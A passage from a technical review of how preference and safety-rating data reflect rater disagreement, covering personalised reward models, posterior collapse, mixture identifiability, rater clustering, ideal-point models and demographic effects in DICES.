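P-SOUPS consists of simulated people with opposite preferences about expertise, informativeness and style, who disagree about nearly every pair of responses, so a pooled reward model can't do well. The gap between methods reached 36%. Personalised methods also did clearly better on PersonalLLM. On the Reddit data, all the methods performed about equally well except one, which asked a language model to infer the rater's taste from three past examples and did about as well as guessing.

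*LoRe*'s gain on the same Reddit source shrank when each rater supplied more pairs. Dong and colleagues had far more data for each rater because they selected the five people who had judged the most pairs, and the advantage largely disappears in their comparison. This suggests that at least part of *LoRe*'s gain came from learning the shared reward with less data.

Dong and colleagues attribute the difference between datasets to "room for personalisation", the gap between a pooled model's accuracy and the consistency of an individual's own choices. Consistency limits accuracy because no model can reliably predict someone who chooses inconsistently. They suggest that human consistency is unlikely to exceed 0.9. If so, a model that always predicted the majority's choice on the Reddit data would be within 3 to 9 points of the limit.

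That estimate is rough. Nobody measured how consistent the five raters were, and each rater's own vote counts towards the majority, so even if all five judged a pair at random, each would agree with the majority 69% of the time. Personalisation works best on datasets with simulated raters, but these also leave the most room for it to improve predictions, because simulated raters are perfectly consistent by construction.

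A rater-specific part can also help one rater without changing the average much. One of the eight reward models in PersonalLLM agreed with the majority on only 33% of pairs. The pooled model predicted its choices badly, but a model trained only on those choices predicted them well. A few real raters might likewise have unusual tastes, and predicting their choices better would barely change the average over 200 people.

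### When the model ignores the rater variable

Some personalised models fail to use the rater's data at all. Variational preference learning, which Poddar and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes a rater's past comparisons and produces a probability distribution over a list of hidden traits, z. The decoder computes the reward of a response from its text and z. A new rater needs no fitting, because the encoder estimates their traits from a few comparisons in one step.

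The two parts train together to maximise

average log-probability of the rater's choices given z − β · KL

The KL term measures how far a rater's distribution is from the standard normal distribution used for every rater. For a single trait with mean μ and variance σ², it equals (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)/2. If the encoder places one rater at μ = 1 and another at μ = −1, both with σ² = 1, the term is 0.5 for each. It is zero for both only if both have μ = 0 and σ² = 1, in which case z no longer distinguishes them. Distinguishing raters therefore increases the KL term, so training favours it only if it improves the predictions.

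*Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) reports that training often ends with the same distribution for every rater. This failure, called posterior collapse, was already known from other models of this kind. The decoder learns to predict choices from the text alone, so the personalized model becomes an ordinary shared reward model.

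They suggest two causes. Comparisons are noisy and hard to compress into a few traits, so z carries little useful information early in training and the decoder learns to ignore it. The decoder also has the full text of both responses, which is enough to predict many choices without z.

Kim and Kim diagnose collapse by counting active units, the traits whose estimated means vary noticeably from rater to rater. They also reverse all of a rater's choices to simulate a rater with the opposite preferences. In a healthy model, the encoder's mean then changes sign and its variance stays about the same, while in a collapsed model neither changes.

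To fix this, Kim and Kim add a training penalty that is smallest when the means for the real and reversed raters point in opposite directions and their log-variances point in the same direction. They also allow distributions with more complex shapes than a normal curve and adjust how strongly z affects the reward.

The test used UltraFeedback-P, where each simulated rater chooses the response that GPT-4 scored higher on one quality, such as honesty or helpfulness. With four types of rater and an 8-billion-parameter model, variational preference learning had no active units at any of the three values of β tested. At the middle value its accuracy was 57.1%, about the same as an ordinary Bradley–Terry model's 57.4%. The swap-guided version kept 96% of its units active and reached 62.2%.

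A latent variable can be active without being useful, though. With only two types of rater and the same β, 91% of the original method's units were active, so the encoder was giving different raters different traits. Yet the method predicted 62.7% of choices, barely more than the Bradley–Terry model's 62.6%. A model therefore needs to be tested on held-out judgements even if its units are active.

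Removing the penalty on z does not necessarily prevent collapse either. In the experiments with two types of rater, the smallest β left no active units in either language model, while the middle value left about 90% active. This fits Kim and Kim's explanation that collapse comes partly from how the encoder and decoder learn, not just from the penalty.

In data from people, it is hard to tell collapse from a real lack of individual differences. *LoRe* reports that variational preference learning reached 58.2% on new PRISM raters, less than the shared model's 61.0%, and that the estimated traits barely changed when raters supplied more examples. This is consistent with collapse, although the coding fault makes these figures uncertain. Reward Basis Decomposition fits each δᵤ directly, so it has no encoder that could collapse. Its null result remained when Eldagla and colleagues removed the penalty.

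### Giving people someone else's traits

In *VISTA*, Xu, Adams and colleagues (2026) did find that individual traits improved predictions in data from real people, but the data were survey answers, not judgements about AI responses. They inferred hidden traits from some of a person's answers and predicted the others, then repeated the predictions with the traits of an average person and with those of another respondent chosen at random. Their model builds on variational preference learning and includes the swap-guided penalty. They also fitted *LoRe*'s low-rank model for comparison.

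The World Values Survey data cover topics such as religion, politics and immigration, and respondents in the US and UK answered about 130 items each. PrimeX contains Americans' answers about their general beliefs, such as whether the world is safe, and their opinions on medicine, science and risk. In the results below, the model uses 18 answers about general beliefs to predict the opinions. Food2D is simulated, and its random choices limit accuracy to 66% even for a model given each rater's true taste.

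| Data | Raters | Model | Own traits | Average traits | Another person's traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey | 848 people | VISTA | 78.9% | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| World Values Survey | 848 people | LoRe | 75.9% | 70.2% | 69.6% |
| PrimeX | 858 people | VISTA | 63.2% | 61.5% | 61.2% |
| PrimeX | 858 people | LoRe | 62.5% | 61.5% | 61.5% |
| Food2D | 300 simulated | VISTA | 62.5% | 49.7% | 51.1% |
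| Food2D | 300 simulated | LoRe | 59.1% | 49.7% | 50.7% |

The shuffled comparison tests whether the model uses each person's own traits. It gives each person someone else's traits but keeps the overall set the same, so a model that ignores z would predict equally well with either. All the differences between the "own" and "another person's" columns are statistically clear.

Comparisons with another person's traits overstate the value of knowing the person, because somebody else's traits can be misleading. On the World Values Survey, Xu and colleagues' model scored 8.7 points higher with a person's own traits than with another person's, but 6.2 points higher than with average traits. The 6.2-point gain is the better measure of what personalisation adds to a shared model. Using average traits corresponds to setting δᵤ to zero in Reward Basis Decomposition.

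The low-rank model can therefore find differences between real people when the data contain strong ones. Survey items suit this because someone who says religion is important in their life will probably answer other questions about religion similarly. Nearly everyone also answers many of the same questions, so the model can learn which answers go together. A choice between two AI responses depends partly on things most people want, such as a correct answer, so it reveals less about the person.

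PrimeX is a closer comparison, because the model has to apply what it learns from one kind of question to another. On PrimeX, Xu and colleagues' model gained 1.8 points over average traits, and the low-rank model gained 1.0. Even a 1.0-point gain would probably have been visible in the test on Community Alignment.

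## Do raters fall into types, or around ideal points?

Eldagla and colleagues looked for a separate reward direction for each rater, which is hard to estimate from a few dozen judgements. A mixture model needs fewer judgements per rater. With four types, the analyst learns four reward functions from everyone's judgements and then only has to work out which one suits each rater. Ideal-point models also need little data per rater, and they can represent a preference for the middle of a scale, such as for answers of medium length.

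### Fitting a mixture

The analyst starts out knowing neither each rater's type nor the types' reward functions, so the usual way to fit the model is expectation–maximisation. This method alternates between estimating how likely each rater is to belong to each type, given the current reward functions, and fitting a separate Bradley–Terry model for each type, given those estimates.

Suppose every pair contains a longer and a shorter answer, and types differ only in their probability of choosing the longer one. The analyst starts by guessing that this probability is 0.8 for type 1 and 0.3 for type 2, and that half the raters belong to each type. Eva judges three pairs and picks the longer answer twice. Finn also judges three pairs and picks the shorter answer every time.

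1. *Assign raters to types by probability.* Eva's choices have probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 under type 1 and 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063 under type 2. She therefore belongs to type 1 with probability 0.128/(0.128 + 0.063) = 0.67. For Finn the figure is 0.02.
2. *Refit each type.* Eva's choices count 0.67 towards type 1 and 0.33 towards type 2, and Finn's count 0.02 and 0.98. The share of type 1 becomes (0.67 + 0.02)/2 = 0.35. Its probability of choosing the longer answer falls to 0.64, and that of type 2 falls to 0.17.
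3. *Repeat* until the numbers stop changing.

No round makes the observed choices less probable, but the process can stop at a solution that is better than similar ones without being the best overall, so analysts usually try several starting points.

The assignment multiplies the probabilities of all of a rater's choices, so it becomes more certain as the rater makes more choices. If Eva had judged nine pairs in the same proportions, her probability of belonging to type 1 would be 0.89 under the starting guesses.

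### What one judgement per rater can reveal

Without rater identifiers, the analyst has to treat every choice as if it came from a different person. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous forced choices about a pair then determine only the average preference. A 50–50 split could mean that half the raters always prefer A and the other half always prefer B, that every rater wavers and is equally likely to choose either, or that nobody has a preference and people pick at random because they have to answer. Collecting more anonymous choices would confirm the split but not show which explanation is right.

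Adding a second pair doesn't solve the problem if each rater judges only one of the two pairs. In the invented populations below, raters of each type pick that type's favourite 90% of the time.

| Population | Choose A over B | Choose C over D | Choose both A and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone undecided | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Half like A and C, half like B and D | 50% | 50% | 41% |
| Half like A and D, half like B and C | 50% | 50% | 9% |

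Only the last column, which needs linked judgements, tells the populations apart.

Asking a rater about the same pair twice also helps. Saravanan and colleagues subtract the rate at which people contradict their own earlier answers from the rate at which two different people disagree. The difference equals half the variance between raters' average answers, with A coded as +1 and B as −1. In a population split evenly between two fixed camps, different people disagree half the time and nobody contradicts themselves, so the difference is 0.5 and the variance is 1. If everyone is equally likely to choose A or B each time, both rates are 0.5 and the variance is zero.

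The variance across raters in their chance of picking answer A measures lasting disagreement, but it does not show that raters come in types. If two equally large types favour opposite answers 75% of the time, the variance is about 0.06. It is also about 0.06 in a population without types where people's chances of picking A are spread evenly from 7% to 93%.

Restricting the form of the model can rule out some mixtures even when the data are anonymous. For example, if each type has a single score for each of 50 items, those scores have to account for the choice rates of all 1,225 pairs. But the conclusion then depends on the assumed logistic curve being right. Fang and colleagues also call Bradley–Terry mixtures "notoriously difficult to analyze". *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes work by Chidambaram and colleagues, who argue that subpopulations can be impossible to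 separate using pairwise choices alone and that researchers should collect richer feedback.

### How long a ranking has to be

Raters can give richer feedback by ranking several responses. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to rankings by treating each ranking as a series of choices. The rater picks the best response from the whole set, then the best of those that remain, and so on. At each step, the chance of picking a response is proportional to e raised to the power of its score.

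*MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapts an earlier proof that a mixture of k such models, one for each type, can be unidentifiable when each ranking contains at most 2k − 1 responses. Two types need rankings of at least four responses, four types need eight, and twelve types need 24. One opening turn in PRISM has up to four scored responses, so it could distinguish at most two types.

Their example has two equally common types, one that ranks the responses A-B-C-D and one that ranks them B-A-D-C. If each rater ranks only three of the four responses, the data look the same as if the types were A-B-D-C and B-A-C-D. A ranking of three responses can give the order of A and B or the order of C and D, but not both. These are the same two ways of pairing tastes as in the table above. A rater identifier would solve the problem without longer rankings, because it would link a rater's choice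 between A and B to the same rater's choice between C and D.

The proof covers a single set of responses. A reward model that reads text can also learn from similarities between prompts, so short rankings might be less of an obstacle in practice. But in a synthetic experiment by Li and colleagues, a small language model trained on pairs did no better than chance at identifying which of three or four types had produced a judgement. It succeeded once the rankings were long enough.

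MoPLEx lengthens the rankings in existing data by having a language model write extra responses and placing them all below the ones already ranked. It then fits the mixture by expectation–maximisation. Nobody judged the extra responses, so they contain no information about anyone's taste. Li and colleagues prove that the types are identifiable in the enlarged rankings, but the proof applies to rankings in which any response could come first, and in the data they construct an original response always does. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee that the method will find the right types.

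It did find many of them in two datasets with simulated raters.

| | UltraFeedback | PERSONA |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated types | 4 scoring criteria | 12 invented profiles |
| Responses in each original ranking | 4 | 2 |
| Test rankings | 452 | 258 |
| Assigned to the right type, earlier mixtures | 27% | 18–20% |
| Assigned to the right type, MoPLEx | 71% | 57% |
| Pairs ordered correctly, one shared model | 58–63% | 57–58% |
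| Pairs ordered correctly, earlier mixtures | 58–61% | 50–53% |
| Pairs ordered correctly, MoPLEx | 75% | 76% |

The earlier mixtures are three methods, including *MiCRo*, that learn from pairs. Guessing among four types would be right 25% of the time, so these methods barely found the types on UltraFeedback.

Only part of MoPLEx's gain comes from having types. When Li and colleagues ran their method on UltraFeedback with a single type, it ordered 65.5% of pairs correctly, more than the other shared models did. Allowing four types added 9.5 percentage points.

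These results don't show that people fall into types. The four "raters" in UltraFeedback are the criteria helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness, and Li and colleagues kept only examples whose rankings differed across these criteria. They also set the number of types in advance. MoPLEx assigns a type to each ranking rather than to each rater, so it doesn't test whether one person's judgements share a type.

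### One language model can look like several types

Researchers who use a language model as a simulated rater usually assume that it behaves like one person. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this on seven open-weight models. Each model compared 50 items in pairs, with four wordings of the question and both orders of presentation. In nearly every case, the models' choices contained more cycles than a single ranking with independent noise could explain, even with the wording and order held fixed.

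They then fitted a Bradley–Terry mixture, in which each choice comes from one of several rankings, and counted the rankings in a way that gives less weight to rare ones. Two equally common rankings count as 2, while two with shares of 90% and 10% count as 1.4. In moral dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, the count ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. For human answers to the same kind of dilemma, pooled from many people, the count was 2.6, so DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers were more varied than the human ones by this measure.

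However, the count can also be high on questions that don't involve values. OLMo 3 7B had a count of 4.9 when asked which of two US cities has more people. Because that question has a correct answer, the model's different rankings of cities are more plausibly different patterns of error than different points of view. In tests on artificial data, the method recovered up to four rankings well but did worse with five, so counts near 5 are the least reliable.

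Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that cycles could have other causes, such as correlated noise or comparisons that depend on a different attribute each time. The human figure of 2.6 has the same weakness. The model draws a new ranking for each choice, so the figure doesn't show that there are two or three kinds of people.

### Clusters of human raters

Some researchers group people directly by how they label text. Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization*, did this for 348 people who had labelled English tweets as sexist or not, and separately for 390 people who had labelled Spanish tweets. They described each rater by three numbers:

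- the "yes" rate, or share of tweets the rater called sexist;
- the share of tweets on which the rater agreed with the majority of the six people who labelled them;
- the entropy of the rater's labels, which is highest when "yes" and "no" are equally common.

They then used k-means, which places each rater in the cluster with the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats. They chose the number of clusters with the silhouette score, which is higher when raters lie closer to their own cluster than to the next one. For English, the score was highest with three clusters. These had average "yes" rates of 0.22, 0.44 and 0.64, and contained 75, 224 and 49 people, respectively.

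For Spanish, two clusters had a better silhouette score (0.465) than three (0.349). But one of the two contained people with "yes" rates from 7% to 89%, too wide a range for Mohammadi and colleagues, who wanted to train a separate language model to imitate each cluster. They chose three clusters because this kept each rater's "yes" rate closer to the cluster's average. That choice was sensible for their purpose, but it means the number of Spanish clusters depended on that purpose as well as on the data.

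The clusters also depend on the choice of features. Entropy depends only on the "yes" rate and is the same for 20% as for 80%, so the three numbers contain only two pieces of information. When Mohammadi and colleagues left out the "yes" rate and again asked for three clusters, the English grouping stayed fairly similar, but the Spanish one changed almost completely, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.14, where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means no more overlap than chance.

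### Types or slices?

The English clusters could easily be slices of one continuous tendency to say "yes". The published cluster sizes, averages and spreads imply a mean "yes" rate of 0.42 across all 348 raters, with a standard deviation of 0.16. If the rates formed a single bell curve with that mean and spread, and there were no types, k-means would still split the raters into three groups, with averages of 0.22, 0.42 and 0.61. Mohammadi and colleagues found almost the same averages. The group sizes match less well, since a bell curve would give a smaller middle group, but the actual clustering also used agreement with the majority.

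The clusters also overlap. Within one standard deviation of each cluster's average, "yes" rates run from 0.35 to 0.53 in the middle cluster and from 0.48 to 0.79 in the highest.

Some of the variation may come from the tweets rather than the raters. The English raters worked in 58 groups of six, and each group labelled its own set of about 57 tweets. A rater whose set contained few sexist tweets would have a low "yes" rate whatever their standards. In one group, all six people landed in the lowest cluster. If cluster membership had nothing to do with the tweets, the chance of this happening in at least one of the 58 groups would be about 0.6%. More likely, this group's set contained unusually few tweets that anyone would call sexist.

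Other ways of clustering raters have similar problems. *You Are What You Annotate* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) represents each rater by the average of the vectors for the labels they gave. In tests on eight language datasets, raters with similar labelling behaviour formed clusters. But if there are only two labels, a rater who says "yes" with frequency p is represented by p × (vector for yes) + (1 − p) × (vector for no). All raters then lie on one straight line and differ only in how often they say "yes". *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) instead groups raters by how often they give the same text the same label, but the analyst sets the number of clusters in advance.

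A better test would compare types with a continuous trait on held-out judgements. For the tweets, a model could estimate how sexist each tweet is and each rater's threshold for saying "yes". If three types predicted new labels better than individual thresholds, that would be evidence for types. Mohammadi and colleagues compare their three models with untrained models, models told to play a role, and always answering "no", but not with a threshold model.

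Their results also show that models trained to imitate groups of raters can exaggerate the differences between those groups. They trained each cluster's model further on that cluster's labels for tweets where the clusters disagreed. The model for the lowest English cluster then labeled 1.5% of tweets "yes", compared with 21.5% for the people in that cluster. The model for the highest cluster labeled 95.3% "yes", compared with 63.5%. Anyone who used those two models as simulated raters would find two very distinct types. Adding tweets where the clusters agreed to the training data brought the rates much closer to the human ones.

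### A taste for the middle

An ideal-point model places raters along a continuum instead of sorting them into types. Suppose the rater who wants an answer of about 200 words now chooses among answers of 100, 250 and 600 words. These lengths differ from the ideal by 100, 50 and 400 words, so the rater prefers the 250-word answer, then the 100-word one, then the 600-word one.

A reward of w × length can't produce this order. If w is positive, the 600-word answer comes first, and if w is negative, the 100-word answer does, so the 250-word answer is in the middle either way.

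The squared distance from the ideal length puts the answers in the right order. With length measured in hundreds of words, the reward −(length − 2)² is −1 for the 100-word answer, −0.25 for the 250-word answer and −16 for the 600-word answer. This expands to −length² + 4 × length − 4, so a model that is linear in both length and length squared can represent this rater exactly.

The low-rank models are linear in an embedding rather than in length, so their reward can already peak at some length if the embedding contains something like length squared. The null result of Eldagla and colleagues therefore neither supports nor rules out ideal points.

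### How PAL combines ideal points with prototypes

In PAL, Chen and colleagues apply the ideal-point formula in a space that they learn from the comparisons:

P(i preferred to j) = h(‖f(j) − f(aᵤ)‖² − ‖f(i) − f(aᵤ)‖²)

Here f is a small neural network that takes a language model's embedding as input, and h is an increasing function such as the logistic. Each ideal point aᵤ is a weighted average of K shared prototypes, with non-negative weights that sum to one, as in *LoRe*. If the prototypes were lengths of 100 and 500 words, a rater with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 would have an ideal length of 200 words. The model couldn't represent a rater who wants 600 words, because a weighted average can't lie outside the range of the prototypes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit for new raters.

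The model describes a new rater with only K weights. Chen and colleagues prove that, with enough raters to learn the shared part, the number of judgements needed from each rater grows with K rather than with the length of the embedding, D. Their proof requires on the order of D² raters, or about a million for an embedding of 1,000 numbers, though fewer might be enough in practice.

The large gains come from data with planted tastes.

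| Data | What determined the choices | One shared model | PAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, raters seen in training | Length rule | 58.9% | 92.8% |
| Reddit summaries, new raters with 10 pairs each | Length rule | 55.4% | 91.6% |
| Pick-a-Filter images | Human choices plus a planted colour preference | 75.4% | 95.2% |
| Pick-a-Pic images | Human choices | 68.0% | 70.0% |

In the Reddit data, the summaries are real, but the choices between them follow a rule. A majority of raters always prefer the longer summary, and a minority always prefer the shorter one. PAL used two prototypes, matching the two planted groups. Neither group has an ideal length, so a reward of w × length would represent both perfectly, with w positive for one group and negative for the other. For Pick-a-Filter, Chen and colleagues added colour filters to images and had one group prefer red tones and the other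 blue.

On Pick-a-Pic, which contains people's own choices between AI-generated images, PAL scored 2 points higher than a strong existing model. PAL did better than that model even with a single prototype, which gives every rater the same taste, so the gain is not evidence that the raters differ. Chen and colleagues suggest that strict instructions and a few very active raters may have made datasets like this one too uniform.

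All the PAL results in the table come from a second version of the method, which scores a response by its inner product with a rater's preference vector instead of by its distance from an ideal point. On an earlier edition of Pick-a-Pic, this version was right 71.1% of the time and the distance version 69.3%. That looks like evidence against ideal points, but the second version gives every response a vector f of length one. For a preference vector z, the squared distance is then

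‖f − z‖² = 1 + ‖z‖² − 2 f · z

The first two terms are the same for both responses in a pair, so the response with the larger inner product is also closer to z. The second version is an ideal-point model on the surface of a sphere. It also lets the preferred point change with the prompt, which may explain its higher accuracy.

### Has anyone tested for a peak?

No study of AI responses appears to have tested directly whether raters' liking rises to a single peak and then falls. PAL's accuracy doesn't show whether there is a peak, because Chen and colleagues don't compare PAL with an otherwise identical model that has no peak. Kirk and colleagues' regression on PRISM couldn't detect one, because it models every additional 100 characters as changing the score by the same amount.

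The economics paper *Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point* (2024) proposes an index for testing whether a person's survey answers are consistent with any single-peaked preference. The test requires choices under several constraints, because one unconstrained answer on a numerical scale reveals little about what the person thinks of the alternatives.

A researcher could show each rater the same AI response written at five lengths and ask for a ranking. Five responses have 120 possible orders, and only 16 of them are single-peaked in length. A rater who ranked at random would produce one of these 13% of the time, so a much higher share of single-peaked rankings would be good evidence that raters have an ideal length. Three responses would make a weak test, because four of the six possible orders are single-peaked. The responses would have to differ only in length, since a rater may dislike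 a 600-word response for its padding rather than its length.

Testing whether raters share one space requires several people to rank the same responses. On a line, the middle of three responses is never the farthest from anyone's ideal point. If each of the three is reliably some rater's least favourite, one dimension isn't enough. With four responses, a line allows at most 7 of the 24 possible orders and a plane at most 18. Zeitlin and Coupette's theorem implies that three dimensions allow all 24.

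The main public datasets of AI responses don't contain such rankings. PRISM raters almost never scored the same responses, and Community Alignment records only each rater's favourite out of four. Any pattern of favourites can be explained by placing raters and responses on a single line, because each of the four responses is the closest one to some point on it. Combining judgements across prompts could still test whether raters share a space, but the result would depend on whether distances in the learned space match how similar raters find the responses.

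## How much do demographic groups explain?

The clusters and prototypes in the previous section had to be inferred from raters' judgements, whereas demographic groups are known in advance. If people in the same group judged alike, demographics could replace hidden traits, and an analyst could predict a new rater's judgements from a short questionnaire. Demographics barely predict scoring habits in PRISM, but DICES is a better test of differences in judgement because of its crossed design.

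### A model with a term for each rater

Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, analysed both parts of DICES together. Their data contain 101,286 ratings of 1,340 conversations by 252 people, with 60 to 104 raters per conversation. Each rating is safe, unsure or unsafe, and the model assumes a hidden score behind it:

score = conversation + rater + demographic groups + noise

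The rating is "safe" if the score is below one threshold, "unsafe" if it is above a higher one, and "unsure" in between. The noise follows a standard normal distribution, and the rater and conversation terms follow normal distributions whose widths the model estimates. This is a multilevel model, because each rating belongs to both a rater and a conversation. It is also Bayesian, so each estimate comes with a range that has a 95% probability of containing the true value, if the model is right.

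In one of the fitted models, the thresholds are 1.10 and 1.35, and the rater terms have a standard deviation of 0.81. A White man with a college degree and average strictness has a score of zero before noise when he judges a typical conversation, so he calls it unsafe 9% of the time. If he is one standard deviation stricter, he calls it unsafe 29% of the time.

Ordinary regression has no rater term, so it treats every rating as independent evidence. Suppose two groups of 50 raters judge the same 350 conversations, and there is no real difference between the groups. Individual raters call 33% of conversations unsafe on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Ordinary regression counts 17,500 independent ratings per group and gives the difference between the groups a standard error of 0.5 points. But each group's average depends on which 50 people are in it, so the real standard error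 is about √(2 × 20²/50) = 4 points. A chance difference of 4 points would look like overwhelming evidence that the groups differ. Adding conversations would make the problem worse, because the calculated error would keep shrinking while the real one stayed near 4 points.

### What the demographic terms add

Homan and colleagues compared models with no demographic terms, models with separate terms for each characteristic, and models with interactions between characteristics, which allow the difference between women and men, for example, to vary by race. They fitted a second series of models to only the 656 conversations for which experts had rated the degree of harm.

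They chose between models mainly by expected log predictive density, which estimates how well a model predicts a rating left out of the fit. A model that gives a probability of 0.70 to the rater's answer scores ln 0.70 = −0.36 on that rating. The total is the sum of these scores over all ratings, and a higher total is better.

| Data | Terms besides rater and conversation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations | Demographics | −47,374 |
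| All conversations | Demographics, with race interactions | −47,349 |
| Rated for harm | Demographics and severity | −26,554 |
| Rated for harm | The same, with race interactions | −26,548 |
| Rated for harm | Demographics and each rater's own response to severity | −26,514 |
| Rated for harm | The same, with race interactions | −26,510 |

The models with interactions have the best totals in both series, and the effects Homan and colleagues report come from these models. But the 25-point gain on the full data is spread over tens of thousands of ratings, and they acknowledge that predictive power is roughly the same without interactions. Letting raters differ in how they respond to severity improved the total by about 39 points, whereas adding race interactions improved it by 4 to 6. The paper doesn't give standard errors for these differences.

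The large apparent benefit of demographic terms probably exists because the models with race leave out the 44 raters who did not report their race. Those raters are 17% of all raters, and the score of these models is 16% smaller in magnitude than the −56,412 that the model without demographic terms gets on the full data.

### Which interactions are clear?

Homan and colleagues report the exponential of each estimate as an odds ratio, which would be correct for a logistic model but not for this one. The table below instead gives the estimates as shifts in the hidden score, where a positive shift means more "unsafe" ratings.

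| Interaction | Shift | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| East Asian × woman | −0.77 | −1.46 to −0.08 |
| South Asian × woman | +0.45 | −0.14 to +1.04 |
| Indigenous × high school or less | +1.14 | −0.23 to +2.75 |
| Indigenous × severity | +0.23 | +0.03 to +0.43 |
| South Asian × severity | +0.09 | −0.04 to +0.22 |
| Latine × severity | +0.14 | −0.10 to +0.38 |

An interaction term is only part of the predicted difference between two raters. The difference between an East Asian woman and a White man is the sum of the terms for East Asian raters (−0.13), women (+0.24) and the combination (−0.77), which is −0.66. Her predicted chance of calling a typical conversation unsafe is 2%, compared with his 9%.

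The evidence for South Asian women and for Indigenous raters with less education is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests, because the intervals for both effects include zero. The second result comes from a subset of 10 Indigenous raters, and its interval is so wide that a rater who starts with a 16% chance of calling a conversation unsafe could end up with a chance anywhere from 11% to 96%.

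The evidence is clearer that Indigenous raters respond more strongly to severity. Their predicted rate of "unsafe" ratings rises from 20% for benign conversations to 53% for extreme ones, while the rate for White raters changes by only 11 points. But only three of the model's 56 interaction terms have intervals that exclude zero, about as many as we would expect by chance if none of the interactions were real. One of the three, between East Asian raters and age, is much clearer than the other two.

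The phase of data collection is also confounded with the rater pool. South Asian raters' predicted rate of "unsafe" ratings rises from 11% in the first of three phases to 63% in the third. Homan and colleagues suggest that raters of colour may be more sensitive to harmful content, which was more common in the third phase. But the first two phases used raters in India and the US, while the third used a different pool, all in the US, and the published formulas have no term for country. When the model uses experts' severity ratings instead of phase, the interaction for South Asian raters shrinks from +1.20 to +0.09. The rise may therefore be due more to the change in raters than to the increase in harmful content.

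### Individuals compared with groups

The published standard deviations also appear to be exponentiated. For the model without demographics, taking their logarithms and squaring the results gives variances of 0.79 for conversations and 0.71 for raters, compared with 1 for noise. Raters and conversations would then together explain 60% of the variance in the hidden score, close to the 59% that Homan and colleagues report. Using the standard deviations as printed would give 92%.

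On this reading, differences between raters make up about 28% of the variance in the hidden score. Weighting the race effects in the model without interactions by the number of raters in each group gives a variance of about 0.29 between racial groups, compared with 0.81 between individuals who share the same recorded characteristics. Race therefore accounts for roughly a quarter of the variance in raters' strictness, or about 13% if South Asian raters are left out. The gap of 0.22 between women and men adds a variance of only about 0.01.

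These rough figures probably overstate the role of race, because sampling error makes group averages look more different than they are. Even so, most of the variation in strictness seems to be between people within the same group.

### Agreement within and between groups

A group can be stricter than average without its members agreeing on which conversations are unsafe. GRASP, the method of Prabhakaran and colleagues, measures that agreement directly. It starts from Krippendorff's alpha:

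alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

If two members of a group disagree on 30% of conversations on average, and chance would produce 40%, alpha within the group is 1 − 0.30/0.40 = 0.25. Agreement between groups is calculated the same way, using pairs with one person inside the group and one outside. If those pairs disagree on 32% of conversations, alpha is 0.20. The group association index is the within-group alpha divided by the between-group alpha, or 0.25/0.20 = 1.25. A value above 1 means that members agree more with each other than with outsiders. Because both alphas are low, a difference of only two percentage points in disagreement is enough to raise the index to 1.25.

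Prabhakaran and colleagues applied this to the 104 retained raters in DICES-350. Neither age nor gender alone gave a significant result. The table shows selected groups.

| Group | Raters | Agreement within | Agreement with others | Index | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 | Yes, after correction |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 | Before correction only |
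| Latine raters | 22 | 0.215 | 0.189 | 1.14 | Before correction only |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 | Before correction only |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 | Before correction only |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 | Before correction only |
| Multiracial women | 4 | 0.041 | 0.131 | 0.31 | No |

Without the correction for the number of tests, six of the 20 groups have a significant index. About two would be significant by chance, because the test counts only the tail nearer to the observed value. Some association with race and gender therefore seems real, although the evidence for any one group other than White men is weak.

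Those nine men chose "safe" over "unsafe" by nearly three to one. A skew like this raises raw agreement, but alpha corrects for agreement expected by chance. If two people each independently call a random 90% of conversations safe, they agree 82% of the time, but alpha is zero. White raters as a whole have the highest raw agreement of any racial group in DICES-350, but their alpha is below average.

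In DICES-350, Asian women agree less with each other than with raters outside their group. One likely reason is that the dataset's "Asian" category combines people whom Homan and colleagues classify separately as East Asian and South Asian. In their model, East Asian women are unusually lenient and South Asian women unusually strict. A broad demographic label can hide disagreement that finer labels would reveal, but finer labels leave fewer raters in each group.

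Those small groups make estimates unstable. Multiracial women have the most extreme index in the table, but it isn't significant, because four raters form only six pairs and random groups of four often produce extreme values. Group averages are also unstable. If individual strictness has a standard deviation of 0.9, the average of five raters has a standard error of 0.9/√5 = 0.40, nearly twice the estimated difference between women and men. DICES-350 has only two White millennials and two multiracial millennials, and Prabhakaran and colleagues judged some combinations of race and age too small to test.

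### Polarization that groups can account for

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, ask how much polarization can be attributed to demographic groups and how much can't be attributed to any group. They measure polarization as the rise to a second peak in the distribution of ratings, divided by the height of the main peak. A distribution with one peak scores zero. If 50% of raters say "no", 10% "unsure" and 40% "yes", the share rises by 30 percentage points between "unsure" and "yes", so the score is 30/50 = 0.6.

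One paper defines *inherent* polarization as the lowest polarization score of any subgroup of at least three raters. If even the least polarized subgroup is still polarized, no grouping of those raters could explain the split. The paper found inherent polarization in two datasets with about five raters per comment, but none in DICES.

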